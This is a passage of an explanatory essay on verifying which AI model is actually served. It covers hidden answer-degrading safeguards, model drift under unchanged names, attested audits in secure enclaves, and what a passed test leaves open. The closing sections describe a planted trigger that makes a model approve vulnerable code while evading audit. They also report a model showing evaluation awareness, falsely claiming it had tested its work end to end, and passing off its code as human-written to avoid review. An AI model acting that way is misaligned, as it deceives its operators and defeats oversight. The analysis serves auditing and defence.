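*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard: people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A rival who gets a refusal can reword the request until the model answers, and with enough attempts can learn roughly where the boundary is. The classifier must therefore also catch the rewordings, which makes it broader and more likely to block legitimate work. Hiding the refusal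 gives a rival much less to learn from, so Anthropic could aim the safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with what it called very few false positives.

This trade-off was real. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

But hiding a safeguard also hides its mistakes. An engineer who got a deliberately weakened answer might spend days on poor code, or give up on a good idea because the test failed. If she had known, she could have used another model or appealed. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which complained that Fable 5 would degrade its answers so that "the average engineer won't notice". Anthropic's low estimate of false positives was hard to correct, because people who were wrongly flagged didn't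 know it and so had no reason to complain.

The secrecy was also a problem for evaluators because, as Punto Informatico notes, nobody could know whether they were seeing the real Fable 5 or a weakened version. A safety researcher measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development would have sent the kind of request the safeguard targeted, and could have reported a reassuringly low score that reflected the safeguard rather than the model's ability. Secrecy would not necessarily have stopped a well-funded rival, which could have run code written by Fable 5 and compared the results with those of another model's code.

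These drawbacks outweigh the benefit of a faster release, at least for a safeguard that alters answers instead of blocking them. Operators can work around a refusal, but they can't correct for a change they don't know about. They also have to take Anthropic's word that no hidden safeguard remains. Unlike a weight commitment alone, attestation could give them better evidence if it covered the serving software, the prompts and any adapters, and if someone independent had read the code.

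### Faults and drift under an unchanged name

Faults can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. In 2025, for example, the systems around the model misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, but a hash of the weights would presumably have stayed valid.

In other cases the model changes under the same name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days. Because the name stayed "GPT-4o", researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. Regulators had a similar problem after reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis say it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one replaced it.

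Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. A name is stable in a given context, such as a period, a region or a group of users, if it always refers to the same configuration there. A safety claim is "bound" if it relies on a name that is stable in every context where the claim is meant to be used. An unbound claim may have been true of the tested system, but nobody can tell from the name whether they are using that system.

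They then tested the most detailed identifier that OpenAI offered, a response field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent 11,600 requests to each of six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account. A name that led to one configuration should have returned one fingerprint, or a few if OpenAI had updated its servers. The most consistent name, a GPT-4o snapshot dated May 2024, returned 37 fingerprints, and "gpt-4.1" returned 223. The most common fingerprint for each name accounted for only 7.2% to 18.8% of its responses, so two random responses from the same name would have matched less than 19% of the time.

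Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints and did not compare the answers, so the model's behaviour may have changed less often than the fingerprint did. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the field means, and a new value could reflect a different group of servers that gives equally good answers. The results still show that an auditor can't use this field to confirm she has reached the system she tested last month. OpenAI has since marked the field deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't include it. Without such a field, an outsider has to rely on statistical tests of the answers, which can detect a change but not identify its cause.

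### Tying an evaluation to the served system

An evaluation can mislead an operator even if nothing has changed since it was run, because the evaluator may have tested a different configuration. Anthropic's system card reports some results for Mythos 5 and others for Fable 5, and labels each one. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, it reports 94.1% for Mythos 5, while Vals AI measured 55.56% for Fable 5 without fallback. An operator using Fable 5 without fallback who verified the weights and then looked up the Mythos 5 score would have greatly overestimated how well her deployment performs on this test.

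To avoid this, the evaluator can publish a hash of what she tested, and the operator's client can compare it with what the server attests. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that does this without requiring the provider to show the auditor its weights or the auditor to show the provider her test questions. The auditor first agrees the test code and questions with a regulator. The protocol then has three stages:

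1. **Preparation (optional).** A TEE starts, generates a key pair and attests to its software and public key. The provider checks the attestation and sends its model, encrypted so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE makes a quantized copy and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
2. **Audit.** A fresh TEE attests to itself in the same way. The provider sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends her encrypted code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model's code nor the auditor's can tamper with the rest of the system. It releases only an overall score, in a signed statement with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
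3. **Use.** The serving TEE fetches the statements from the log, hashes the model that the provider loads and stops if the hash doesn't match. The operator checks the TEE's attestation and sends her prompt. With the answer, she gets a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The test questions stay secret, so the provider can't train the model on them. The operator could later show her statement to a regulator if an audited model gave a harmful answer.

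The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights reduced to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarisation and toxic conversations.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
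| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores, mostly because it needed a larger rented machine. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure matches the table's row for four ordinary cores. By the table's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

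This might be acceptable for the audit alone. Generating a million tokens in the enclave would take just over six days and cost $58, and the auditor would do it once for each release. But in the third stage every customer's answer also has to come from a TEE, and few customers would accept two tokens a second. Schnabl and colleagues have not built a version that runs on GPUs with a protected mode, but they expect it to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

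The scores of the three 4-bit setups differ by no more than chance would explain with 500 questions. The GPU's score was higher, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its precision and a different context size. They also cite a published score of 66.7% for the model, obtained with five worked examples in each prompt. The gap between the GPU and 4-bit scores exposes a weakness in the optional first stage, which lets a provider audit the quantized copy and serve the full model. The public log shows the link between the two, but the audited score isn't the served model's score, and a safety score could differ in either direction. A careful client would accept an audit only if the audited and served hashes matched.

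Even then, the score applies only to the model as the auditor ran it. If the analyst's provider adds a system prompt, an adapter or a set of tools, the auditor would have to test that combination, include its hash in the statement, and repeat the audit after every material change. This may be why providers and auditors mostly refer to a model by name.

### What a passed test leaves open

A test result covers only the cases the auditor tried. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 500 prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. At the analyst's company, which receives 10,000 answers a month, that would mean up to 60 failures a month. The calculation also assumes that her requests resemble the test prompts, but a general safety test may contain nothing like an agent reading her company's code.

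A hidden trigger is harder to find. Suppose someone involved in training taught the model to approve vulnerable code whenever a file contains a particular comment. An attacker would choose a comment that almost never appears by accident. If it appeared in one request in 100,000, a random sample of 500 requests would include it about 0.5% of the time, so the model would almost certainly pass the audit. The trigger is part of the audited weights, so the hash would match, the publisher's signature would be valid, and attestation would correctly confirm that the provider was serving the audited model.

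A model might also behave differently when tested, even if nobody designed it to. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness that it was being evaluated, and did not always say so. This doesn't prove that the model behaves worse in real use, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

A model can also mislead its operator without a trigger or a fault in its deployment. Anthropic's examples of Mythos 5's shortcomings include one case in which the model falsely said it had tested its work from end to end, and another in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Even when the analyst has verified the model's identity, if her agent reports that her web service is sound, she should ask for the test it ran and run that test herself.

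Verified identity becomes more useful once somebody finds a problem. When security researchers publish a flaw in ordinary software, they list the affected versions so that users can check their copies. If a researcher finds a trigger in a model and publishes the hash of its weights, every operator with an attested deployment can check whether that deployment is affected. Operators who have only a model name would have to ask the provider.
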